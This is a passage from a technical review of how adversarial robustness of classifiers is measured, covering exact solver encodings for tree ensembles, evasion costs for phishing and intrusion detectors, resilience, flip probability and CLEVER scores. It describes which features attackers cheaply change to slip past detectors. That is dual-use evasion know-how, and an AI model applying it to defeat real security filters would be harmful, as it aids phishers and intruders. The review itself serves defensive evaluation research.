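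- a is 1 if the share of exclamation marks is at or below 0.378, and 0 otherwise.
- b is 1 if the share of "000" is at or below 0.25, and 0 otherwise.
- s₁ is 1 if the email ends in the spam leaf after the first test.
- s₂ is 1 if it ends in the spam leaf after the second test.
- h is 1 if it ends in the legitimate leaf.

The constraints make these variables behave like the tree:

- s₁ + s₂ + h = 1, because the email reaches exactly one leaf.
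- a = s₂ + h, because the email goes on to the second test only if it has few exclamation marks.
- h ≤ b ≤ 1 − s₂, because the second test leads to the legitimate leaf only if "000" is rare, and to the spam leaf only if it is not.
- h ≥ s₁ + s₂, because the attacker wants the email to end in the legitimate leaf.

The example email has shares of 0.4 and 0.3, so a and b both start at 0, and raising either one to 1 takes one feature change. The solver therefore minimises a + b. The constraints force h to be 1, which forces a and b to be 1, so the minimal evasion cost for this tree is two feature changes. If the cost were the distance moved instead, the solver would minimise 0.022a + 0.05b, where the coefficients are the distances to the two thresholds.

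A larger ensemble has more leaves, and the last constraint sums the outputs of all the trees. Trees with the same test use the same variable for it, as f1 and f3 do when they test whether the proportion of dollar signs is at most 0.05. If two trees test a feature at different thresholds, an extra inequality keeps the results consistent, since a value of at most 10 is also at most 12. Unlike the simpler bounds, this rules out attacks that require the same feature to be low for one tree and high for another.

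Defenders can add their own constraints, for example that exactly one of several yes/no features is present in any real input. The program's size grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble, but the time to solve it can grow much faster.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Finding the minimal cost is hard because it includes the simpler problem of deciding whether any input gets a positive total from the ensemble, regardless of cost, and that problem is already NP-complete. The proof by Kantchelian and colleagues starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A or not B or C".

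The proof turns each clause into a small tree that tests the clause's three variables. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false. If there are 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of this path has the value −13, and all the other leaves have the value 1. An input that satisfies every clause gets a total of 13, while an input that violates any clause gets at most 12 − 13 = −1. A method that could always find an input with a positive total quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. Checking a proposed input is easy because it takes only one pass through each tree.

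The argument also works for a forest that counts votes, even though it has no leaves worth −13. Each clause tree votes negative on the path that violates its clause and positive otherwise, and 12 more trees always vote negative. The positive votes win, by 13 to 12, only if the input satisfies every clause (derived here).

Each clause tree has three tests and is trivial to fool on its own, so all the difficulty comes from the interaction between trees.

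### Tree ensembles and handwritten digits

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues used their encoding to compare seven classifiers that distinguish handwritten twos from sixes. They trained the classifiers on 11,876 images and compared them on 100 test images that all seven labelled correctly.

The two tree ensembles were a random forest of 80 trees and a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They had error rates of only 0.20% and 0.25%, but they were the easiest to fool by every measure of distance in the study, including the number of changed pixels, the total movement and the largest movement. Logistic regression was harder to fool, although its error rate was 1.5%.

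The figures for two of the competitors, a neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary, are observed attack costs, so a weaker attack could explain some of their advantage over the trees. But the trees were also more brittle than two versions of logistic regression and a classifier built from 60 linear functions, for which the solver computed exact costs. A low certified bound for a forest is therefore sometimes accurate.

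Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a boosted ensemble to be more robust. For each new tree, they altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to mislead the current ensemble, then added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. They found the alterations with a fast approximate method that repeatedly changes the pixel that most helps to mislead the ensemble. Over 1,000 rounds, they trained the ensemble on more than 11 million altered images.

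The hardened ensemble had an error rate of 0.20% and appeared to need more changed pixels than any other model. But the solver had not finished its search after a day, so the pixel count is only that of the best attack found in an hour. By the other three distances, smaller changes fooled the hardened ensemble than the original. Better attacks on the hardened ensemble could only make those changes smaller, so this result would still hold.

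More recent results suggest that the brittleness depends on the data and the training method. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports exact checks on six datasets. On a small set of radar signals, an ordinary forest's accuracy fell from 92% to 83% under attack, while the accuracy of a forest trained with a robust method called Groot fell from 94% to 92%. On census data, the ordinary forest lost one percentage point.

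### How long exact answers take

The same 2025 study used the encoding by Kantchelian and colleagues with the free solver SCIP, varying the number of trees from 5 to 125 and their depth from 3 to 9. Solving time grew exponentially with both, or at least as a high power of them. Cutting the number of trees to a tenth made the check 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

With tuned models, the checks took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. Boosted trees were about ten times faster to check than random forests, though the results don't show how much of this came from differences in size. For the forests that were both highly robust and fast to train, checking took 10 to 100 times as long as training.

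These are the times the solver took to decide whether an attack of a fixed size exists. Finding the exact minimal cost is harder and may take considerably longer.

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, do most of the computation once per forest instead of once per input. They first express each tree's vote as a logical formula. A sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts any list in order, then sorts the votes, and the middle position shows which side has the majority. They then convert the result into a decision graph, which is like a tree except that branches can merge. For any input, this graph yields a formula with the conditions that keep the input's label unchanged.

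For the example email, three trees and a majority vote, the formula is (worked out here):

many dollar signs OR (many capitals AND (many exclamation marks OR much "000"))

The filter labels the email spam as long as this is true. The attacker has to break both sides of an OR, so the changes needed for each side are added. Breaking one side of an AND is enough, so only the side that needs fewer changes counts. The inner OR takes two changes to break and the capitals take one, so the AND takes one. The dollar signs take one more, which gives a total of two changes, the true minimum. Adding the changes works only if the two sides of an OR share no features, which the form of the decision graph guarantees.

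Calculating the cost takes time proportional to the length of the formula. Ji and Darwiche can also list all the minimum-cost ways to change the label. The bottleneck is the conversion into a decision graph, and they have no useful bound on how long it takes. They acknowledge that methods which query a logic solver for one input at a time can handle forests with more trees. Their approach therefore seems best suited to a small forest that labels a lot of mail.

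### From many costs to one figure

The most obvious summary is the average. Zhang and colleagues call the average minimal cost over all malicious inputs the hardness of evasion.

Weight evenness is a shortcut for linear classifiers that requires no attacks. It is 1 if all the features have equally large weights and 0 if a single feature has all the weight. The digit experiment supports the idea behind it, since the logistic regression trained to put its weight on few pixels was clearly easier to fool than the other logistic regression.

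As with the attacks on the clustered forest, an average can hide a lot of easy targets. Suppose five spam emails have minimal costs of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12. The average is 4, but a spammer who can make two changes gets three of the five through. The survival rate shows this directly:

S(B) = share of detected malicious inputs with a minimal cost above B

Here S(2) is 40%. Allagan and colleagues calculate this rate for every budget B up to a maximum, then summarise the results as the area under the curve divided by the maximum budget. When costs are whole numbers, this figure equals the average cost divided by the maximum budget, counting any cost above the maximum as the maximum (derived here). With a maximum of 10, the figure for the five emails is (1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 10)/50 = 0.36. Unlike the plain average, it stays finite when some inputs are impossible to disguise.

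These figures don't show which features the attacks use, so Allagan and colleagues also calculate the share of all edits in the minimum-cost attacks that falls on the k most frequently edited features. A share close to 1 for a small k means that a few features account for nearly all the edits. The share depends slightly on which attack the program picks when several tie for the minimum cost, but in their tests, ten random ways of breaking ties changed it very little.

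Attackers can choose the easiest inputs, so a low percentile may be more useful to a defender than the average. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, proposes such a measure for neural networks. The robustness distribution shows how the size of the largest perturbation that the network is certain to withstand varies from input to input. The robustness margin is the size that the network withstands on all but a small share σ of the inputs, such as 5%.

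A low percentile is hard to estimate because few inputs lie below it. Kielhöfer and colleagues therefore fit a log-normal curve to the sizes (a bell curve for their logarithms) and read the percentile from that. About 100 inputs were then enough to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, whereas estimating the percentile directly took at least 200 and was practically useless with fewer than 20.

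The fit assumes that the sizes follow such a curve. The sizes are also often certified lower bounds, because exact values are too hard to compute, so their distribution may partly reflect how good the verification program is. A smooth curve would fit poorly for spam filters where the minimum number of changes needed to flip a message's classification is nearly always one, two or three.

### Four phishing detectors with the same median

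Allagan and colleagues applied several of these summaries to phishing websites. Their dataset contains 11,055 sites, 4,898 of them phishing, and has 30 features coded as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. They set aside a quarter of the sites for testing and trained four types of model on the rest: logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.

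A search finds the minimal cost by testing altered versions of a site in order of increasing cost until the detector accepts one. No lower-cost version can be accepted, because the search would already have found it. With 30 features, this took a median of 0.3 seconds per site. The search stops at a cost of 18.

Moving a feature all the way from suspicious to legitimate costs two units for surface features (such as how the site's links are built), six for intermediate features (such as how long the domain is registered for) and eight for slow features (such as the site's traffic). Moving it one level costs half as much. The table shows the results for 300 phishing sites that all four models detected.

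| Model | Accuracy without attack | Median minimal cost | Middle half of the costs | Edits on the top three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 2 to 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% |

The median attack cost is two for every model, which is no more than one full change to one surface feature. For the gradient-boosted trees, the three most edited features were where the page's links lead, the security certificate and where the page's forms send data. In the comparison of attackers, only 22% to 28% of the sites survived a budget of two, and 2% or 3% survived a budget of four.

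The medians hide small differences between the models. The published areas under the survival curves are 0.076 for logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, and 0.092 for the random forest and XGBoost. These areas seem slightly too low. Fooling a detector always costs at least one unit, so every site survives all budgets below one, which alone adds 1/18, or 0.056, to the area. Yet the paper reports areas between 0.042 and 0.049 for a reduced set of seven features. All the figures make sense if Allagan and colleagues joined the points of the curve with straight lines instead of steps. In that case, the average minimal costs for the full set are about 1.9 and 2.2 (computed here). The random forest and XGBoost are thus slightly harder to evade, but the difference is too small to matter much to a phisher.

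#### The cost floor

Allagan and colleagues explain the identical medians with a proposition about the cheapest possible change. Let c be the cost of that change, and suppose that a share α of the detected phishing sites can get past the detector with a single change of cost c. Then

share of detected sites with a minimal cost of at most c ≥ α

If α is at least one half, the median minimal cost is at most c, because each site counted in α has a successful attack of cost c, so its minimal cost can't be higher.

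The proposition is correct but explains less than claimed. With all 30 features, the lowest-cost change costs one unit, and only 31% of the sites can get past the classifier at that cost. This does not determine the median, which could be 2 or 10. The proposition determines the median only for the reduced set of seven surface features, where 62% of the sites need one unit, so the median is 1.

They also argue that no classifier can get above the floor unless the features or their costs change. But α depends on the classifier. A detector that labelled every site as phishing would have an α of zero, and a more sensible one might lower α by spreading its decisions over more features. All four models were trained in the ordinary way, so their similar medians don't show that robust training would fail, though they are good evidence that switching between standard models doesn't help.

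#### Making some changes impossible

The strict cost schedule rules out completely faking the slow features. With all 30 features, it made practically no difference because the lowest-cost attacks didn't require those features. The median remained 2, and every site could still evade every model.

The schedule did matter for a set of eight features, most of them slow. With this set, between 17% and 19% of the sites could not evade the three tree-based models within the maximum budget, but logistic regression gained no protection. The eight features include the low-cost security certificate, and at least 97% of the lowest-cost attacks started by changing it. The sites that couldn't evade detection were mainly those whose certificate already looked legitimate and so could not be improved. For the other sites, the median was still 2. Accuracy was also lower with this set, at 90% for the random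 forest instead of 95%.

These medians depend on the assumed costs. When Allagan and colleagues doubled the cost of all surface changes, the median for the gradient-boosted trees doubled to 4. When they raised only the cost of changing the certificate, the median rose to 3 with the eight features but stayed at 2 with all 30, because attackers could change other surface features instead. The median of 2 therefore means little by itself. The more useful finding is that a defender has to deal with all the low-cost attacks at once.

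#### The limits of the assumed attacker

The attacker in this study can only make features look more legitimate. Real phishers can also add harmless content that confuses the detector, or exploit errors in the program that extracts features from a page. Allowing these options could only lower the minimal costs or leave them unchanged, and some of the sites still caught under the strict schedule would probably evade detection.

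Other assumptions make the attacker too strong. The exact search allows unlimited queries, which made little difference, and assumes that every feature can be changed separately. On a real page, changing where the forms send their data might defeat the purpose of the attack, and the study doesn't check whether the altered sites would still work. The study also leaves out the phishing sites that a detector misses from the start (10% for logistic regression and 5% for XGBoost). Including them at a cost of zero would lower all the averages.

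### When the test inputs are lucky

All of these summaries depend on which inputs are in the test set. *Beyond Robustness*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, gives an example with one small tree and two test sets of ten inputs each. The inputs in the two sets differ only slightly, and the tree labels nine of ten correctly in both. But it withstands every permitted attack on seven inputs in the first set and only four in the second, because more inputs in the second set lie close to a threshold. A defender who tested the tree on the first set would be too confident in its robustness.

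They therefore propose a stricter measure, resilience. A classifier is stable on an input if no permitted attack changes its answer, and robust if the answer is also correct. It is resilient on an input x if

- it is robust on x, and
- it is stable on every input in a chosen neighbourhood of x.

The second condition requires only stability, since nobody knows the correct labels of inputs that were never collected. In the example, both test sets have a resilience of 40%.

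In their experiments, the neighbourhood contains every input whose features each differ from those of x by at most a small amount ε, and the attacker can move any feature by up to δ. Resilience is then the same as ordinary robustness against a stronger attacker, who may first move every feature by up to ε and then carry out the original attack (derived here). This is because any neighbour can be reached from x by changing one feature at a time in small steps. Each step is a permitted attack on a stable input, so the label never changes along the way. Resilience can therefore be seen as a safety margin whose size the defender still has to choose.

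#### Finding the unstable regions

Calzavara and colleagues look for all the regions where an attack could succeed, without using test data. Ordinary verification programs check one input at a time, so they can't cover the infinitely many inputs in a neighbourhood. For a single tree, Calzavara and colleagues' method follows boxes of inputs from the root to the leaves and records which ones the attacker can push across a threshold, and at what cost. If the attacker can push some inputs from a leaf with one label to a leaf with the other, those inputs form an unstable region.

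For an ensemble, the method starts with the unstable regions of all the individual trees. It discards a region if the majority vote is certain to stay the same after the attack, keeps it if the vote is certain to change, and otherwise splits it into smaller regions and repeats the check, up to a fixed number of rounds. The remaining regions cover every unstable input and perhaps some stable ones. A robust input is therefore resilient if its neighbourhood lies entirely outside these regions, and the share of inputs that meet this condition is a certified lower bound on the true share of resilient inputs.

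#### How much the measure changes

In their 2022 experiments, Calzavara and colleagues created 100 variants of each test set by moving every input slightly, and kept only variants with roughly the same accuracy. The attacker could change one feature. For an ordinary ensemble of seven trees on breast cancer data, robustness ranged from 90.4% to 95.6% in one setting, while accuracy varied by only 1.5 percentage points. This test set has only about 137 inputs, so the range in robustness is a difference of about seven inputs (computed here). The gap between the best and worst of 100 variants also overstates the error to expect from a typical test set.

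They also combined the variants into an unlucky test set. If any variant contained a nearby input that the attacker could exploit, they used it in place of the original input. This gives an upper limit on resilience, so the true value lies between the last two columns of the table. All the ensembles have seven trees and were trained in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | Robustness on the original test set | Robustness on the unlucky test set | Certified resilience |
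|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 64.9% | 63.6% | 62.3% |
| Cod-RNA (genetic data) | 68.6% | 64.0% | 61.2% |
| Breast cancer | 92.6% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| Sensorless (motor faults) | 98.5% | 93.5% | 91.2% |

The differences are moderate for these ensembles, but for single trees they can be large enough to reverse a ranking. On the motor data, a tree with at most five tests per path was robust on 93.3% of the inputs, compared with 76.3% for a tree with at most three. But the larger tree was resilient on only about 40% of the inputs, compared with 46% for the smaller one. A defender who looked only at robustness would have picked the larger tree, which is more fragile around its test inputs.

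Robust training helped on the same data, where an ensemble of seven trees trained with the Treant method was robust on 99.9% of the inputs and resilient on at least 99.3%. On the breast cancer data, robust training raised robustness from 92.6% to 95.6%, but certified resilience fell from 88.1% to 87.4%.

The analysis is slow for all but small ensembles. On the diabetes data, which has eight features, analysing nine trees took seconds, but analysing 17 took about 16 minutes on 20 parallel threads. A defender who stops early still gets a valid but less precise lower bound. Early trials with handwritten digits suggested that 784 features may be too many.

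For yes/no features, resilience as defined in these experiments is identical to robustness if ε is less than 1, because the only valid input in the neighbourhood is x itself (derived here). The same is true of the three-valued features in the phishing data. For resilience to add information, a defender would have to define the neighbourhood differently, for example as all emails that differ in one word, and use a verification method that can handle that definition.

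## Flip probability under random changes

Exact solvers find the smallest change that fools a classifier, but they are too slow for many models. A simpler method is to change the input at random many times and count how often the prediction flips. This works for any classifier, even one whose inner workings are secret. But attackers don't choose their changes at random, so a low flip rate doesn't mean the classifier will withstand an attack.

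### The definition

The flip probability around an input x is

flip(x) = P( h(x′) ≠ h(x) )

where h is the classifier and x′ is a randomly altered version of x. The number means nothing without the rule for drawing x′. For an email, the rule might be to pick one of 57 features at random and copy its value from another email. For a photograph, it might be to shift every pixel by a random amount of up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The same classifier can have a low flip probability under one rule and a high one under another.

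A classifier is probabilistically robust on x if flip(x) ≤ κ, where κ is a tolerance. A tolerance of 1% allows one random change in 100 to flip the prediction. Some researchers count wrong labels instead of flips. The two counts are the same if the classifier labels the original input correctly, but differ if it doesn't.

Flip probability is an average over random changes to one input, whereas influence is an average over inputs for one feature. If all features are yes/no and each random change flips one of them, the average flip probability over all inputs equals the average influence of the features (derived here).

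### The case for tolerating a few flips

Adversarial training, the usual way to make a neural network harder to fool, searches for the most damaging change to each training example and trains the network on the result. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is too conservative. Networks trained this way mislabel more unaltered inputs and, for some problems, need far more training data. Robey and colleagues attribute this to rare changes, which take up very little of the space around an input, but guarding against them lowers the classifier's accuracy everywhere. They propose ignoring a small share of the possible changes.

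Their clearest argument is a mathematical example in which two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, separated by a straight boundary. A change can move a point by up to ε in any direction. If the classifier has to withstand every such change, it loses some accuracy, and the loss doesn't vanish as d grows. If it may fail on a fixed share of the changes, however small, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

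This happens because only movement along the line between the two clouds matters, and a random change in many dimensions is almost entirely at right angles to that line. With 784 dimensions, as in a small image of a digit, only 1% of random changes move a point more than about 8% of ε towards the other class (computed here). A classifier with a tolerance of 1% therefore only has to withstand movements of up to about 8% of ε in that direction. But an attacker who knows the direction can move a point the full ε, about 12 times as far, so random changes are a poor substitute for an attack when testing robustness.

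For each training image, Robey and colleagues' method draws a batch of random changes and minimises the average loss over the worst of them. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network labelled 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 84.4% for a network with standard adversarial training. It labelled 88.6% correctly under at least 99 of 100 random changes, compared with 82.3%. Under a directed attack, however, it labelled only 0.7% correctly, compared with 47.1% for the adversarially trained network.

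For a camera with a noisy sensor, the first network seems like the better choice. For a spam filter, it would be a disaster.

### What a sample can prove

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object to probabilistic robustness even as a measure of random failures. They argue that nobody provides the justification the tolerance needs, and that results with different tolerances are hard to compare. They also list the property as unverifiable from samples. A finite number of draws cannot settle whether the flip probability is below κ, so a tester must add a second parameter, the significance level α, to limit the risk of a wrong verdict.

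The second point is true of every quantity that people estimate from samples, and statisticians have a standard way to deal with it. Suppose a tester makes n independent draws and sees k flips. If the true flip probability were κ, the chance of seeing k flips or fewer would be

Σ (n choose i) · κ^i · (1 − κ)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to k

If the exact test's p-value is at most α, the tester can conclude that the flip probability is below κ. Mu and Lim recommend this test because common approximations are unreliable when the true probability is close to zero.

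When there are no flips, the sum reduces to (1 − κ)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for κ gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 3/n. The table gives a few values computed for this report.

| Draws without a flip | Upper bound on the flip probability, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image, which is too few to certify a tolerance of 1% for any single image, even if no draw produces an error. Mu and Lim criticise the small sample on similar grounds. An image with a true flip probability of 2% has a 40% chance of passing, with at most one error in 100 draws (computed here). Averages over thousands of test images vary much less, but some individual images still pass or fail wrongly.

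Bounding the flip probability for many inputs at once requires a stricter test than bounding it for one. If 10,000 draws for each of 1,000 emails produce no flips, the upper bound that holds for all the emails together with 95% confidence is about 0.1%, compared with 0.03% for a single email (computed here).

Mu and Lim misread a confidence interval in one of their examples, which has two errors in 30 draws and a tolerance of 1%. The approximate interval lies entirely above 1%, which is evidence that the error probability exceeds the tolerance, but they take it as evidence that the probability is below the tolerance. Since their exact test gives no evidence that the probability is below 1%, they conclude that the approximation overstates robustness. An exact test for a probability above 1% gives a p-value of 0.036 (computed here), so the two methods agree.

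#### Averaging away the tolerance

Mu and Lim's alternative, tower robustness, is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label when both the input and the change are random. It uses no tolerance and is easier to explain, but because it is an average, it doesn't show how the failures are distributed.

Suppose that for 2% of spam emails, every random change flips a spam filter's label, and for the rest, none does. For a second filter, 2% of the random changes to each spam email flip the label. If both filters label all the unaltered spam correctly, both have a tower robustness of 98% on it. With a tolerance of 1%, the first filter is probabilistically robust on 98% of the emails and the second on none. With a tolerance of 5%, the first is still robust on 98% and the second on all of them (computed here).

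Mu and Lim are therefore right that the choice of tolerance can reverse a ranking. But their average removes a difference that matters a lot to a spammer, who can get any email past the second filter by sending about 50 random variants.

They also derive bounds on tower robustness from the share of inputs that pass the exact test. These bounds can be very loose. If 95% of inputs pass with a tolerance of 1% and a significance level of 5%, the bounds are 85% and 100%. Testing one random change to each of 10,000 test inputs would estimate the same average to within about half a percentage point (both results are this report's own calculations).

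#### What a clean sample leaves open

A run of 10,000 draws without a flip does not rule out a successful attack. If a filter has 57 yes/no features and a random change alters four of them, there are 395,010 possible sets of four. If changing exactly one of these sets flips the filter's decision, 10,000 draws will miss it 97.5% of the time. The bound of 0.03% allows up to 118 such sets (computed here), and an attacker needs only one of them.

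The bound also depends on the rule for drawing the changes. If the tester always flips four features, the bound doesn't apply to flipping five, or to a spammer who rewrites the whole email.

### One feature out of 57

The difference between random and informed changes is largest when a classifier relies on few features. Suppose only one of a filter's 57 yes/no features affects the label. A random single change picks that feature with probability 1/57, so the flip probability is about 1.8%. A defender who tolerates a flip probability of up to 5% would call the filter robust, but an informed attacker can flip the label by changing that one feature.

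If the attacker instead has to change two particular features together, a random pair has a 1 in 1,596 chance (0.06%) of being the right one. The flip probability has fallen by a factor of 28, but the minimum number of features the attacker must change has only risen from one to two. With three features, the flip probability would be 1 in 29,260 and the minimum would be three (all figures computed here).

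Flip probability therefore falls steeply as the number of features grows, even if the filter becomes no harder for an informed attacker to evade. If a filter has 1,000 features instead of 57 but depends on only one, its flip probability is 0.1%, yet an attacker who knows which feature matters still needs only one change. When classifiers have different numbers of features, differences in their flip probabilities mostly reflect how many useless features each one has.

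A defender has no reason to sample single changes to yes/no features, because trying all 57 takes less work than 100 random draws and gives an exact answer. An attacker who knows nothing about the filter but can query it freely can do the same.

### How training methods compare

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks need special training to withstand random changes. It covers 229 models, spanning 10 network designs and seven image datasets. The training methods include ordinary training, six kinds of adversarial training, and several methods aimed at lowering flip probability, such as training on images with random noise and the method of Robey and colleagues. A hybrid called AT-PR uses attacks to find regions around an image where every change fools the network, then trains on a point in the largest such region.

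For each test image, the benchmark draws 100 random changes. It measures how often, on average, the prediction stays correct and what share of images meet a given tolerance. Both figures exclude images the network mislabels before any change. Zhang and colleagues also ran directed attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

The table gives results for ResNet-18, a common network design, on CIFAR-10. The random changes move each pixel by up to about 8 steps on a scale of 255. The second and last columns were computed for this report. The second is 100% minus the published average, and the last is the published share meeting the tolerance multiplied by ordinary accuracy.

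| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Average flip probability | Correct under AutoAttack | Meets 1% tolerance, of correctly labelled images | Meets 1% tolerance, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 2.4% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.9% | about 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9% | 1.3% | about 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 0.3% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% |
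| Standard adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 0.4% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 98.1% | 85.9% |

The ordinarily trained network in the first row withstands 97.6% of random changes but no directed attacks. Training on random noise cuts the flip probability by more than half but doesn't make the network noticeably harder to attack.

Adversarial training lowers both kinds of failure. A network that no permitted change can fool has a flip probability of zero, though a network with a flip probability of zero can still be fooled by a rare permitted change. Zhang and colleagues describe robustness to random changes as a by-product of adversarial training. Even when the random changes were four times as large, the standard adversarially trained network had an average flip probability of 5%, compared with 30% for the network trained on noise and 53% for the ordinary one. The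 adversarially trained network also did better under Gaussian noise than a network trained on Gaussian noise, with 92% of predictions still correct at the largest noise size, compared with 70%.

Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest from results like these that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at flip probability. But standard adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 percentage points.

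#### Which images to count

The last column of the table reverses the ranking in the column before it. The network trained on random noise classifies 89.4% of all test images correctly and still does so under at least 99% of random changes to each image. For the best adversarially trained network in the table, the figure is 85.9%. The adversarially trained networks lead in the previous column because it excludes the images they misclassify before any change is made.

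The choice of images also explains most of the apparent conflict with the 2022 results. Zhang and colleagues found that the code by Robey and colleagues included images that the classifier mislabelled, and removed those images. Dividing the 2022 figures by ordinary accuracy makes roughly the same correction. This gives 94.4% for Robey and colleagues' method and 97.6% for standard adversarial training (computed here), so the order reverses there too.

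Zhang and colleagues argue, correctly, that a network that keeps a wrong label isn't robust in any meaningful sense. But the formula in the 2022 paper requires the correct label, so an image that stays wrong counts as a failure, and including such images lowers the score. Both versions are legitimate. Counting every image measures how often the system will be right under noise, while leaving out those that were already wrong measures how much damage the noise adds.

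Adversarial training has other drawbacks. The standard adversarially trained network scored about 11 percentage points higher for robustness to random changes on the training images than on the test images, compared with a gap of about 5 points for the network trained on random noise. The adversarially trained network flips on only 0.4% of random changes to test images it classifies correctly, so these scores probably also count images the network misclassifies without any change. Most of the gap would then be a drop in ordinary accuracy on new images. Standard adversarial training also took 30 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 3 seconds for training on random noise, 61 for the method by Robey and colleagues, and 160 for AT-PR.

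### Intrusion detectors under random and directed changes

These figures all come from images. The intrusion detectors Zaro tested, including the random forest that remained robust under an exact search, allow the same comparison for network attacks.

Zaro trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of network traffic. The detectors were a random forest, XGBoost, a convolutional network and a transformer adapted to tabular data. Each raised a false alarm on about 1% of harmless connections and caught at least 99.9% of attacks of the types it had trained on.

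The attacker may change 42 of the 82 features. These describe what the attacker's own computer sends and when, such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets. The victim's replies, the protocol and certain technical flags stay fixed. The budget limits how far each feature can move on a logarithmic scale. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and the largest budget, 0.5, lets the attacker multiply it by five.

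The random test moves each feature up or down by the full budget, choosing the direction at random. The strongest directed attack on the neural networks uses steps of the same size. It tries a step in either direction on one feature at a time and keeps the step if it lowers the detector's suspicion score. Two rounds take at most 168 steps (computed here), while there are about 4.4 trillion possible combinations of directions.

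The table gives the share of attacks that each detector still caught at the largest budget. For the two tree ensembles, it also gives the lower bound from the exact search.

| Detector | Random changes | Step-by-step attack | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.8% | at least 98.8% |
| XGBoost | 99.9% | 99.3% | at least 99.3% |
| Transformer | 98.8% | 66.7% | not run |
| Convolutional network | 96.7% | 18.7% | not run |

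The random forest and the convolutional network differ by about 3 points under random changes and by 81 points under directed changes. A defender who saw only the results for random changes might reasonably choose between them on speed or price.

The random scores are of some use, since at this budget they rank the four detectors in the same order as the directed attack. At a budget of 0.2, the two rankings disagree on the neural networks. The convolutional network scored 99.9% under random changes and the transformer 99.7%, but under the directed attack the transformer scored 94.6% and the convolutional network 90.9%. The difference between the random scores is too small to mean anything. This is a practical problem because random changes hardly separate the detectors at the budgets attackers could realistically use.

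The average also doesn't show how the random flips are distributed across connections. The convolutional network missed about 3.3% of the randomly altered attacks. If every connection had this same chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 168 random versions of each would succeed 99.6% of the time (computed here) and wouldn't need the directed search. If the misses all came from the same few connections, random retries would almost never work on the rest. A defender would need to test each connection with repeated random changes to tell these cases apart.

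#### The limits of the comparison

The largest budget, 0.5, is a stress test, and Zaro doesn't present it as a realistic attack. At a budget of 0.2, the convolutional network still caught 90.9% of attacks, so most of the gap appears only when the attacker can make large changes to the features. The result at 0.5 ranged from 7.1% to 31.5% across training runs.

The random-change test used 14,642 connections per run, the step-by-step attack used 2,253 and the exact search used about 1,000 at most. These different sample sizes could explain differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between the columns, but not a fall from 96.7% to 18.7%.

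The attacker is stronger than most real ones in some respects, because it can see the detector's exact suspicion score and query it freely, while real detectors usually reveal less. The attack also changes numbers in a table, not actual network traffic. Most of the altered connections were inconsistent. For example, the bytes per second no longer matched the total bytes and the duration. When Zaro repeated the attack and corrected these values after every step, the convolutional network caught 20.7% instead of 18.7%, so the inconsistencies don't explain the weakness. Even with the corrected values, it might not be possible to produce the traffic.

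Nobody knows yet why the forest was so robust. Zaro suggests that many of the forest's tests use features the attacker can't change, but didn't check this. If that's the reason, the forest could be fragile against an attacker who can change more features.

These scores don't predict how well a detector handles new kinds of attack. When Zaro left one type of attack out of the training data and tested on it, the random forest caught an average of 76.2% of these attacks across six types, XGBoost 40.2%, the convolutional network 25.8% and the transformer 22.8%. XGBoost caught about half as many new attacks as the forest, even though it was as robust to altered versions of known ones.

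### Extrapolating beyond the sample

If the dangerous changes are too rare to appear in a sample, a tester can try to infer them from the most extreme cases that do appear. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) does this with a measure called the CLEVER score.

The score is based on a valid lower bound on how far an attacker must move the input. Suppose the network's output for the correct class exceeds its output for another class by a margin g, and this margin can't shrink by more than L per unit of distance. The attacker then has to move the input by at least g/L to close the margin. If the margin is 6 and the steepest slope nearby is 2, the distance is at least 3.

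L, the steepest slope anywhere in the neighbourhood, is hard to find. CLEVER draws random points around the input in batches, measures the slope at each point and records the largest in each batch. It then fits a curve to these maxima using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme values, to estimate the largest slope that an unlimited sample would contain.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, pointed out that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, and that the estimate can be too high. This is likely when a network masks its gradients, meaning that the slopes at typical points are poor predictors of how the output changes over a larger distance. Attacks that follow the slope fail for the same reason, so CLEVER can be wrong in the cases where a defender most needs a check on a failed attack.

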